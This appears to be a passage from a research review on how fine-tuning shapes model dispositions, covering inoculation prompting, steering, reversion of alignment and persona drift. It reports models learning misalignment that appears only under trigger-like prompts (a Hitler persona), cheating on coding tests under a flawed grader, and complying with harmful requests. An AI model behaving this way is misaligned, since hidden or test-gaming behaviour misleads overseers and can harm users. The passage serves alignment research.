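Inoculated models might learn the bad behaviour in full but show it only when a prompt resembles the one used in training. In the equation above, the change under the ordinary prompt is small if x_s is close to T, because there is little to learn. It is also small if h is close to zero, because what the model learns doesn't carry over. Training could then add a fixed shift under the inoculation prompt, and the model would still look normal without that prompt. Successful inoculation therefore doesn't rule out displacement unless h is known.

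Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. When asked its name in a question that requested the same format, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", a method called inoculation. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten resulting models identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the instruction, the rate was close to 100% in the nine models where inoculation had worked.

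The behaviour's return under the original prompt fits both explanations. If the prompt supplies part of the distance to the target, restoring it should bring the model back there. Other prompts are more informative, because if training changed the model equally in every context, a prompt that used to discourage the behaviour should still discourage it. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the Hitler persona back at substantial rates, although the results varied a lot between training runs. Similarly, a model trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt became misaligned when told to be "a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model did not.

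Two later papers also suggest that training changes the effect of a prompt. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the inoculation prompt used an invented token. Before training on risky advice, the models showed the same low rates of misalignment under a default test prompt and three prompts with cues related to inoculation. After training, all three prompts with cues produced more misalignment than the default. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce activations closer to those under the inoculation prompt. Both results are easier to explain if the model learned the behaviour for a range of similar contexts.

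Dubiński and colleagues also ran an experiment that narrowed the gap between the model's existing behavior in the training context and the training data. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using answers that either GPT-4.1 or a Qwen model had produced under the inoculation prompt. GPT-4.1 had much less to learn from its own answers. When given the inoculation prompt again after training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6% if it had trained on Qwen's. The model trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under two altered versions of the prompt, one with the opposite meaning.

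A smaller gap therefore led to less learning, as attraction predicts, but the model still learned something that depended on the prompt. The gap may not have been quite zero, because the researchers had discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", along with refusals and correct answers, to avoid training on an exact copy of the model's normal output.

### Steering away from the trait

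Steering a model away from a trait during training separates the two explanations more clearly. If the model learns the trait only for the steered state, removing the steering should leave less of the trait, whichever direction the steering was in. If training closes the gap between the model and a target, steering away widens that gap, so the model should show more of the trait once the steering stops.

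Drake and Eberstadt found the increase in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, training all its weights on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24.2% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, averaged over three training seeds. Steering it away from the misaligned persona during training raised this to 49.7%, with an increase of at least 23 percentage points for every seed. Steering with random vectors of the same size gave 15.5% to 19.4%. Nadaf describes the increase as going from 24% to 51%, with a single seed per condition. Those figures match the first of the three seeds, so the result is better replicated than that description suggests.

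The size of the effect also fits attraction, which predicts an increase of ks, proportional to the push. With the first seed, misalignment rose from 24.0% to 37.8% at a steering strength of 2 and to 51.2% at a strength of 4. These are increases of 0.65 and 1.20 in log-odds, so doubling the strength nearly doubled the effect. Drake and Eberstadt likewise conclude that training compensates for the steering. A trait tied to the steered state would instead have weakened when the steering stopped. The slightly lower rates with random vectors may reflect a small effect of that kind.

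This is good evidence against a fixed shift, but it comes from one model and one dataset. Drake and Eberstadt also steered a model toward the persona while training it on insecure code, and it became no more misaligned than with random steering. Attraction predicts that too, but 7-billion-parameter Qwen models hardly become misaligned from this code even without steering, so there was little misalignment to prevent. Another check would be to test the model trained on medical advice with the steering still on. If training had closed the gap completely, the model would give misaligned answers about 24% of the time, like the model trained without steering.

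Steering away from a direction is different from removing it. When Drake and Eberstadt removed the persona component from the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model during LoRA training on insecure code, misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. They attribute the difference from the medical result to the data, and warn that removing the persona can backfire when the training examples are openly harmful. But Nadaf prevented misalignment entirely by removing a persona subspace during training on openly harmful advice, so the type of intervention probably matters more than the data.

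As Nadaf notes, training can compensate for the subtraction of a fixed vector. The weights can add the missing amount back, and this becomes a surplus when the steering stops. Removing the component along the vector instead sets it to zero at the chosen layers, whatever the weights do. Adding to that component there can't reduce the loss, so there is no training pressure to build up a surplus.

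## How later training brings earlier behaviour back

Fine-tuning an aligned model on new data often revives behaviour from before its alignment, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One explanation is that further training pulls the model back toward its pretrained disposition. Another is that alignment training shifted the model's dispositions and further training undoes part of that shift. After a single round of alignment, the two explanations predict the same dispositions. Many of the results could also come from an ordinary pull toward the new data.

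### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call an aligned model's tendency to revert to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity". They explain it by treating a language model as a compression program. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token to which the model gave probability p. Better prediction therefore means a shorter code, and lowering the training loss is the same as compressing the training data further.

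Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the alignment data and D₃ the data for later fine-tuning. Ji and colleagues assume that the model learns the pooled distribution,

p(y) = (|D₁|p₁(y) + |D₂|p₂(y) + |D₃|p₃(y)) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|),

where |Dᵢ| is the size of a dataset and pᵢ(y) is the frequency of response y in it. Their theorem concerns a small D₃ that grows. The model's fit to the alignment data then changes about |D₁|/|D₂| times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If there are 1,000 times as many pretraining data as alignment data, a little further fine-tuning disturbs the alignment about 1,000 times as much.

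The proof assumes that the response probabilities in all three datasets follow Pareto distributions, in which a few responses are far more common than the rest. The distributions must have identical parameters and be independent of one another. Ji and colleagues describe this assumption as their main theoretical limitation.

The pooling is a bigger problem, because it treats the model as if it had trained on all the data at once, whereas fine-tuning normally uses only the latest dataset. Suppose refusals make up 1% of the relevant responses in the pretraining data and 99% in alignment data a thousandth the size. The pooled refusal rate is 1.1%, so alignment training would have had almost no effect. The signs are also inconsistent. The theorem measures fit as a constant minus the code length, so an increase should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues interpret it as worse compression.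 The theorem motivates their experiments better than it explains the results.

### Whether deeper alignment reverts faster

In the main experiments, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one version, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples had better scores before the negative training, but their scores fell faster during it and ended up worse than those of the other models. The decline eventually slowed, which the researchers attribute to the models nearing their pretrained distribution.

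A pull toward the negative data would also make the initial decline faster, because SFT takes larger steps when the model is farther from the training data. The change of order is more surprising. It requires a negative retention slope, which neither attraction nor displacement can produce, so the extra positive training must have altered something besides the score, such as how readily the model learned from the negative examples.

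Larger Qwen models declined faster at first and more slowly later, and so did versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining. This fits the idea that more pretraining data pulls more strongly, but bigger and better-trained models may simply learn faster from any new data. A similar pattern appeared when the negative training came first, so the effect isn't specific to good behaviour.

Ji and colleagues also tested whether it is easier to train a model back to its earlier behaviour than forward to its later behaviour. They saved a model after each third of an SFT run, collected the saved models' answers to new prompts, and trained each model on another's answers. Training a later model on an earlier model's answers gave a lower loss than the opposite in all 27 comparisons. With Llama 2 7B and the Alpaca instruction data, the loss was 0.167 when the last model was trained on the first model's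 answers and 0.235 when the first was trained on the last's. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so if models with less training give more predictable answers, those answers would be easier to imitate from any starting point.

### Driving and rebound forces

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive how far a single SFT step moves a model. Their alignment score S is the probability that the model gives an aligned response, averaged over prompts x:

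S = E_x[Σ π(y|x)],

where the sum runs over the responses y that count as aligned. In practice a judge model decides which ones count, so S is a rate of behaviour like the others in earlier sections.

The simplest case has responses of one token, each with its own logit. Let a(y) be the distribution of the model's aligned responses, b(y) the distribution of its other responses, and q(y) the distribution of responses in the training data. A step of size η changes the score by

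ΔS = ηS(1 − S)(F_drive + F_rebound), with

F_drive = Σ q(y)[a(y) − b(y)] and

F_rebound = (1 − S)Σ b(y)² − S Σ a(y)².

Dividing ΔS by S(1 − S) converts it to a change in log-odds, so the sum of the two forces is the rate at which the log-odds change.

The driving force is positive if the training data resemble the model's aligned responses more than its other responses. The rebound force depends only on the model's current state. Its term Σa(y)² measures how narrow the aligned responses are. This term equals 1 if the model has a single aligned response and 1/n if it has n equally likely ones. If S is 90% and the model's other responses are spread equally over ten possibilities, the rebound force is −0.89 when the only aligned response is one stock refusal, and −0.08 when there are ten equally common refusals. The formula therefore predicts that a narrow disposition is easier to reverse.

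The pretrained model doesn't appear in the formula for the rebound force, so the force doesn't pull toward it, despite the name. If there is only one response of each kind and the aligned one makes up a share q of the data, the driving force is 2q − 1 and the rebound force is 1 − 2S. Their sum is 2(q − S), the ordinary pull of SFT toward its data. Without a driving force, the rebound force would move S toward the point where S Σa(y)² equals (1 − S)Σb(y)². If both kinds of response are equally narrow, that point is 50%, whatever the pretrained rate was.

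The full formula sums these contributions over the tokens in a response and weights them by the neural tangent kernel, which links training prompts to test prompts. The formula relies on the kernel's relative pattern staying stable during fine-tuning. Measuring the forces directly in a large model is impractical, so Huang and colleagues tested only the formula's qualitative predictions.

### What a reversal leaves behind

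Huang and colleagues trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in three stages of 8,192 examples each. In the safety experiment, the models learned safe answers, then unsafe ones, then safe ones again. In the second stage, safety quickly fell to its baseline, no matter how long the first stage had lasted. Models trained on harmful advice likewise lost most of their misalignment after a few steps on good advice.

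Huang and colleagues tested the effect of narrowness with four sets of safe responses, ranging from one fixed refusal to answers rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets reached lower safety rates, and they lost safety faster than other models with the same safety rate. This remained true when the second stage used Alpaca, which has little to do with safety, and the researchers say this isolates the rebound force. However, they had also trained every model on Alpaca before the first stage, to teach it to follow instructions, so the second stage may simply have pulled the models back toward what that earlier training had taught them.

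Each model began the third stage from the point in the second stage where its score matched the baseline, to within 0.5 percentage points for safety and 3 points for misalignment. Although the models behaved alike at that point, those with a longer first stage relearned the behaviour faster. They also still assigned higher probabilities to the first-stage data. The table gives the log-probability per token for Gemma 2 2B at the matched points, averaged over three training seeds.

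| First-stage data | No first stage | 128 steps | 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | −1.38 | −1.15 | −1.04 |
| Favourable film reviews | −2.99 | −2.88 | −2.86 |
| Unfavourable film reviews | −3.04 | −2.92 | −2.90 |
| Harmful advice | −2.33 | −2.16 | −2.14 |

After 1,024 steps of safety training and a complete reversal of the score, a typical token of the safe answers was still about 40% more probable than in the model with no first stage. Some of this increase may come from the reversal itself. Training on unfavourable film reviews also helps a model predict favourable ones, because both discuss actors and plots. A longer first stage may have required a longer reversal. Training a model only on the second-stage data would show how much of the increase comes from the reversal.

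The formula shows how a hidden residue of earlier training could speed up relearning. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmful requests, choosing equally among ten refusals, and its harmful answers are also spread equally over ten possibilities. If the training data always use the same one of those refusals, the two forces add up to 0.16. Now suppose earlier training has left the refusal rate at 20% but made the model choose that refusal in half of its refusals. The forces then add up to 0.52, so re-alignment starts about three times as fast. Equal starting rates also didn't guarantee equal results in the models that Tice and colleagues pretrained on different text.

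### Drift toward the base model

Reversion can also happen when the training data don't oppose the earlier alignment. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, scored three models on 24 traits, such as sycophancy, power-seeking and care for the user. For each trait, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on 50 examples of that trait, then measured the change in every trait's log-odds, in units of that trait's standard deviation. They calculated a trait's drift by averaging its change over all the runs that targeted other traits.

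In the post-trained model Qwen3.5-9B, the drift pointed toward its base version. Across the 24 traits, the drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base and post-trained versions. The model claimed more often to be sentient (a change of 0.72), complied with more harmful requests (0.56) and cared less about the user (−0.99). The correlation shows that the traits tended to move in the direction and order expected from a return to the base version, but it doesn't measure how far the model moved.

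Some of the correlation arises because a trait near one end of the scale has more room to move inward than outward, and the base model may also score nearer the middle. After controlling for each trait's baseline level, the correlation was 0.72. The training data are another possible cause, since examples of narcissism or spitefulness could easily make a model less caring. Hunter and colleagues therefore also trained models on data designed to show no particular trait. These models changed much less, by 0.15 for claims of sentience and −0.34 for care. The correlation between their changes and the difference from the base model was only 0.43, which is barely distinguishable from chance with 24 traits.

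Models may also take on the dispositions of whichever model generated their training data. In an earlier version of the experiment, Hunter and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses that other models had generated without any instruction to show a trait. When the responses came from Qwen3-8B, Llama's changes correlated at 0.90 with the initial differences between Qwen and Llama. The correlation was 0.71 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.38 for Nemotron, which was no better than chance. At least with the Qwen and GPT-4.1 mini data, training seems to have pulled Llama toward the dispositions in the data.

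The researchers also fine-tuned copies of a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, on 24 different traits. The activations of all 24 copies shifted partly in a common direction, which accounted for about half the length of each shift. Because the copies started as base models, the common shift can't have been a return to the base model.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured how close fine-tuned models were to their pretrained and aligned versions. They trained two aligned models on 3,000 harmless examples from Dolly, a set of instructions and answers. In some runs they chose the examples with the largest gradients, and in others those with gradients closest to the median. The table gives the KL divergence (a measure of how much the outputs differ) from each earlier version and the share of attacks that got a harmful answer.

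| Model | Gradients of examples | Divergence, pretrained version | Divergence, aligned version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Largest | 0.14 | 0.25 | 18.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Near median | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Largest | 0.51 | 0.14 | 15.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Near median | 0.68 | 0.06 | 4.9% |

Before this training, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Qwen and 3.2% against Llama. Training on the examples with the largest gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions and farther from their aligned ones. But Bach and colleagues found that these examples were mostly short-answer tasks, such as classification, where an aligned model would normally write more. If pretrained models tend to give shorter answers than aligned ones, training on short answers would also make the outputs more like the pretrained version's.

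The weights provide weaker evidence. In parts of the last layer, large gradients were slightly closer than moderate ones to the direction between the aligned and pretrained weights. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the cosine similarity was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for moderate ones. The middle layers showed no such difference.

### Training objectives that limit drift

Vennemeyer and colleagues, who found that dark personality traits increased after long SFT on harmless tasks but not significantly with a KL penalty, also tested two preference methods. DPO increased these traits too, while odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) did not. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

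L = L_SFT − λ ln σ(ln π(y₁) − ln π(y₂)),

where y₁ is the preferred response, y₂ the rejected one and λ the weight of the preference term.

The KL result doesn't separate the two readings, because the penalty pulls the model toward its aligned starting point, which should limit drift whatever causes it. ORPO is more informative because it has no reference model. Its rejected responses were unsafe, so training kept favouring safe behaviour, but the same was true of DPO, and its models still drifted. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO anchors the model, yet SFT alone produced the most drift. ORPO may also have changed the models less overall. After 800,000 tokens of maths training, accuracy was 60.0% with ORPO, compared with 73.5% for SFT with inoculation prompts.

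A stable personality didn't guarantee resistance to jailbreaks. Averaged over all lengths of maths training, jailbreaks succeeded 11.5% of the time with the KL penalty, 8.5% with SFT and 6.8% with ORPO. The study compared the fine-tuned models with their aligned starting points, not with the original base models, so it can't show whether the drift in personality was a return to pretrained behaviour.

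### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Some alignment training may be harder to undo. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained an OpenAI model with reinforcement learning (RL), using 5% of the data to reward traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In 44 of 53 independent tests of alignment, safety and health advice, it outperformed a model trained on standard RL data with the same amount of computing.

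The researchers then fine-tuned both the model and a version from before any of this RL to give bad medical advice. The table shows how much each score fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test | Before RL | After beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec | 0.27 | 0.16 |

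The RL-trained model's medical advice worsened nearly as much as the comparison model's, but far less misalignment spread to other subjects. Ji and colleagues found the opposite, that more alignment training led to faster reversal, but they added SFT examples rather than RL. Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that RL may entrench a persona that a few steps of SFT would only elicit. They caution that any large amount of RL might do this, because the comparison model had none.

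The limits of the scale could also exaggerate the difference. The same shift in log-odds takes fewer points off a score near the maximum than off one near the middle. On tests where the RL-trained model started near the maximum, a fixed shift could therefore produce much of its apparent resistance.

### Separating the two readings

Let x_B be the disposition of the base model and x_A = x_B + d its disposition after alignment. If later training erases a share e of the displacement d, the result is

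x' = x_B + (1 − e)d = (1 − e)x_A + ex_B.

This is the attraction equation with k = e and the pretrained disposition as the target. So after one round of alignment, measuring a disposition before and after further training can't distinguish the two readings, however many traits or models the experiment includes. The correlation of 0.88 in Qwen3.5-9B fits both equally well.

The predictions can differ if alignment had two stages. Suppose a base model shows a bad trait on 80% of prompts, the first stage lowers this to 50%, and the second lowers it to 12% (log-odds of −2). If later training closes half the distance in log-odds to the pretrained disposition, the rate rises to 42%. If it undoes half of the second stage's shift and leaves the first stage alone, the rate rises only to 27%. With enough training, the rate would approach 80% in the first case and 50% in the second. The predictions are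 the same if later training undoes both stages equally, so this test can detect erasure only when it affects recent training more.

The faster re-alignment that Huang and colleagues found favours partial erasure, because the models had returned to their baseline score but not to their original state. It isn't decisive, because the reversal stopped as soon as the scores matched, and an unfinished pull toward the pretrained model could leave the same traces. Continuing the reversal with neutral data would help settle this. If the model's whole output distribution is returning to its pretrained form, both the extra probability of the first-stage data and the advantage in relearning should fade.

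A third possible explanation is that the aligned model moves toward the new data. Giving the same neutral training to the base model and its aligned version would test this directly. If the aligned model is returning to its pretrained disposition, or losing a displacement, the base model should stay roughly where it is. If the new data set the target, both models should move toward that target. If it lies between them, the base model should become more aligned and the aligned model less aligned. Hunter and colleagues trained both Qwen3.5-9B and its base version on the same trait datasets, so their measurements could already provide a retention slope for each trait.

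Llama tends to take on the dispositions of the models that wrote its data, and fine-tuned base models share a common shift. Both findings are hard to explain without some influence from the data or from fine-tuning in general. But given the correlation of 0.72 after controlling for the baseline level, some of the drift may also be a return to the base model. Training one aligned model on neutral responses from several authors would show how much each contributes. The part of the drift that changes with the author comes from the data, and only the part that stays the same could be a return to the base model.

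## Whether a trained disposition holds across contexts and long conversations

A model's behaviour can still change a lot after training ends. It can move away from its usual character in a long conversation, or lose a trained persona when it works as an agent. Some models also settle into characteristic patterns, which researchers call attractors, when they talk for long enough. These attractors don't show whether training pulls different models toward the same disposition.

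### Two meanings of "attractor"

In training, an attractor is a target disposition that models approach as their weights change. In a conversation, only the text changes, so an attractor is a state that one model returns to after something pushes it away.

The same equation can describe both. *Drift No More?* (2025) models the divergence D between a model and a reference at turn t as

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ,

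where g is the systematic change, η is random variation and δ is the effect of reminders. In its experiments, divergence fluctuated around a limited level instead of growing throughout the conversation. If g is a pull of strength c toward a level D*, then without noise or reminders

Dₜ₊₁ = (1 − c)Dₜ + cD*.

This is the attraction equation, with turns of conversation in place of training.

A model can return to its own resting level during a conversation even if fine-tuning did not pull models toward a shared target. Suppose fine-tuning shifts Models A and B by −2, to log-odds of −3.39 and −0.61, and a provocative message then raises both by 2. If half of the remaining increase disappears with each turn, both models are within 0.25 of their resting levels after three turns. Both return strongly, but the gap between their resting levels is still 2.77, as displacement predicts. Training could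 also bring two models to the same disposition without making either tend to return to it during a conversation.

### Drift away from the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far models move from their default character in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three open models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and answer 240 questions in each. They averaged the activations for each role to get a role vector. The Assistant Axis is the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus the average of the role vectors. The further a response's activations lie along this direction, the closer the model is to its default assistant character.

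Another language model then played the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models stayed near their default in conversations about coding and writing. They moved much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

Distance from the default assistant makes harmful behaviour more likely but doesn't determine it. When the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, the distance after the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers (0.39 to 0.52). Angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default assistant, but the demon roles produced more harmful answers.

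Drift may also be less gradual than the word suggests. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next response's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved from the previous response's. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on where it was before. But they didn't use the previous position as a predictor, and each message also depends on the conversation so far. Asking the same neutral question after conversations that had drifted by different amounts would show how much of the drift persists.

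One conversation suggests that models can return to their default assistant behavior after moving away from it. Qwen 3 32B, told to play a broker of insider information, moved far from its default and answered unethical questions. It returned after a series of practical questions, and then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repetitions. Lu and colleagues describe this as an "Assistant attractor". But practical questions tend to produce assistant-like answers, so the questions may explain the return, rather than a pull toward the default.

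The researchers also created such a pull artificially. Their method, activation capping, changes an activation h to

h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v,

where v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is a minimum position on it. Activations above the minimum stay as they are, and those below it move up to it. Two activations at −3 and −1 would both move to a minimum of 2, whereas adding a steering vector would leave them 2 apart. Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on tests of ability. In replayed conversations, it also stopped the models from encouraging a user's delusions or suicidal thoughts. The weights stayed the same throughout, so a pull toward one state during a conversation need not come from training.

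### Prompted and trained personas over many turns

Personas set by a system prompt can also fade. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the model's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation grows.

Baines and colleagues compared a system prompt with a personality adapter for reducing openness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over 15 turns, the prompt's effect faded and openness returned to the unmodified model's level, while the adapter kept it low throughout. Activation capping also had a lasting effect. The methods' effects were not equally strong at the start, so the comparison doesn't isolate their durability.

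The result is consistent with a disposition that returns to a resting level during a conversation, where the prompt moves it away temporarily and the adapter changes the resting level itself. But the test used only one starting model, so it can't show whether training shifts the disposition by a fixed amount or pulls it toward a target.

Fine-tuned personas aren't always steadier than prompted ones. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated real participants in court hearings, school board meetings and council meetings. A classifier accepted 51% to 61% of the fine-tuned models' remarks as typical of the intended speaker, compared with 26% to 38% for models that were only prompted. Between the first and last tenths of a meeting, this share changed by 2 to 14 percentage points with fine-tuning and by 2 to 7 points without it. However, the models' input included at most 1,024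 tokens of the conversation at a time, which may have kept the prompts' influence from weakening.

Models can also drift in very long sessions on topics that seem safe in short ones. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined 23 models from 10 organisations in long coding sessions with agents. Some drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Replacing the earlier conversation with a summary did not reliably restore the original persona. Lu and colleagues found little drift in coding conversations, but their conversations lasted at most 15 turns, and they measured activations rather than the style of the answers.

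### Where conversations between models end

If a model has a resting state, conversations between two copies of it should tend to end in similar ways. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) reports a test of this using 20-turn debates on 20 contested topics. Each response was converted into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning, and the average for the topic was subtracted. When copies of the same model debated each other, the debates started close together across models but ended in a different region for each model. This also happened when the copies had no assigned sides, and repeated runs with selected models ended in similar regions.

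These debates show that models have characteristic endings, but not whether they return to them after a disturbance. Pairing different models comes closer to testing this. On average, the two models' final responses were 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only 27% of the way toward its partners' usual endings, while GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way, although nano was paired with only one other model. Haiku often commented on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do so more often.

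The percentages for individual models are probably too high. If a model's debate with its copy happens to end in an unusual place, its next debate will probably end nearer its average. That average also tends to lie in the direction of the partner's ending, so some of the movement is counted as the partner's influence even if the partner had none. This problem doesn't affect the 23.6% figure. Repeating the debates between copies would show how much of the apparent pull comes from chance.

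*Models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that two copies of GPT-5.2 usually end up designing elaborate technical systems when they talk freely. When the researcher added a system prompt forbidding such designs, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the models had produced a branching decision system.

The post also followed the open model OLMo 3 through training. At step 6,000 of SFT, every conversation ended with the copies repeating the same two messages word for word. After DPO, the conversations became much more varied. By step 2,300 of the final reinforcement learning stage, four of the five conversations ended in short, meditative phrases. Exact repetition was a very strong attractor in conversation, but later training moved the model away from it.

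The way some long conversations end may reveal little about any model's disposition. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* found that when a text is repeatedly paraphrased, it ends up alternating between two versions, even when different models take turns. Repeatedly feeding a model's output back in as the next input may be enough to cause this.

### Behaviour learned under one system prompt

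Whether a trained disposition carries over to other contexts can also depend on the prompt used during training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a default persona influences a model's behaviour in every context, while each system prompt adds a local persona. Training under a prompt that produces behaviour close to the default should change the shared persona, so the new behaviour spreads to other contexts. Training under a more unusual prompt should mainly change the local persona.

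One of their examples shows that a default can persist under a conflicting prompt. They trained Qwen3-4B without a system prompt until it accepted every harmful request in a test. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests lowered acceptance to 26.2%, but the original model accepted none with or without that prompt.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained two models on four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and cheating on coding tests. They repeated the training under 15 system prompts, which produced 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they calculated

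narrowness = B(training prompt) − average B(other prompts),

where B is the level of the behaviour. They also measured how much each prompt changed the original model's activations on 10,000 web texts, compared with the default prompt. The more a prompt changed the activations, the narrower the learned behaviour tended to be. The correlation was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

To test whether closeness to the default causes behaviour to spread, Zhao and colleagues first trained models to respond under an unusual prompt as they would under the default one. Behaviours learned later under that prompt spread more widely in all nine cases. With a prompt describing a playful mentor, the narrowness of cheating fell from 18.5 percentage points to −0.1. In a control, training on two unrelated prompts hardly changed the distance from the default. The narrowness of sycophancy still fell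 from 26.0 to 16.9, and that of cheating rose from 18.5 to 26.0. Changes of up to about 10 points may therefore have causes other than closeness to the default.

The default persona may also be less special than the theory suggests. A prompt close to the default could be close to many other prompts too. The linear approximation would then predict that training on it affects many prompts, even without any hierarchy, because training on one prompt has more effect on others with similar gradients. Measuring how close each training prompt is to each test prompt, and to the default, would help distinguish the two explanations.

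Zhao and colleagues also used their theory to limit the spread. While training the model to mention goblins under one prompt, they added a KL penalty for changing its responses under the default prompt. In Qwen3-4B, the penalty reduced the rate of goblin mentions under the other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56.0% to 61.0%. The same training can therefore change a disposition greatly in one context and very little in others.

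The penalty had a different effect in reinforcement learning on coding problems with a flawed grader. Cheating fell from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and the model kept most of its gain in accuracy. Inoculation prompting left cheating at 23–45%. The researchers suggest that the penalty made cheating too rare to be discovered and reinforced during training.

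### From chat to agentic tasks

Tool use can differ from chat much more than chat prompts differ from each other. Baines and colleagues made their personality adapters by modifying the character training method from *Open Character Training* (Maiya et al., 2025).

*Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, tested the original method on ten personas, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones, in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. A classifier used to identify the persona from the model's writing scored 0.86 to 0.94 on chat responses, but only 0.29 to 0.55 on emails that the models wrote while working as agents with tools. A perfect score is 1, and chance is about 0.09. Some personas carried over to the emails much better than others.

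The classifier was trained on chat responses, so it might have been less accurate on emails even if the personas were equally strong. In a control test, the models only had to draft an email, without the agentic instructions. Most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that the agentic setting caused more of it than the email format did.

Training on documents about AI can have a similar limit. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, training on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI changed behaviour in similar scenarios but not in more realistic chat and agent tests.

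### Similar behaviour with different internal changes

Models that play a character equally convincingly can differ in how much they treat its beliefs as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave models historical personas, such as Darwin, using prompts, SFT and the character training method of Maiya and colleagues. They compared these models with ones that had become broadly misaligned after harmful training.

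To measure internal changes, they used a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations. They scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. For the personas, they tested false claims that people of the period believed, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". For the misaligned models, they used other false statements, many of them harmful. They also had the models assert each claim and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

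| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Used the claim in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful training | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After SFT, the model identified itself as the historical figure 98% of the time but usually abandoned that figure's false beliefs when challenged. Models defended false claims at similar rates after character training and harmful training, but harmful training changed the truth score more than twice as much. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that SFT mostly selects a character the model can already play, while harmful training partly changes its view of the world.

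The difference between the last two rows may be smaller than it looks. The paper also gives 0.12 as a result from an earlier layer and reports a rise of 0.20, relative to similar false claims, at the layer used for harmful training. The probe may respond to how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. The contrast between SFT and character training is clearer because it appears in the models' answers as well as in the probe's results.

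### What an average score hides

The retention slope can depend on which contexts a test includes, even if the training is the same. Suppose that before training, Model A shows some bad trait 20% of the time and Model B shows it 80% of the time, in both chat and agentic tasks. Training lowers both models' rates to 5% in chat but doesn't change them in agentic tasks. The table shows the average rate after training for different mixtures of tasks.

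| Tasks in the test | Model A | Model B | Retention slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 5% | 5% | 0 |
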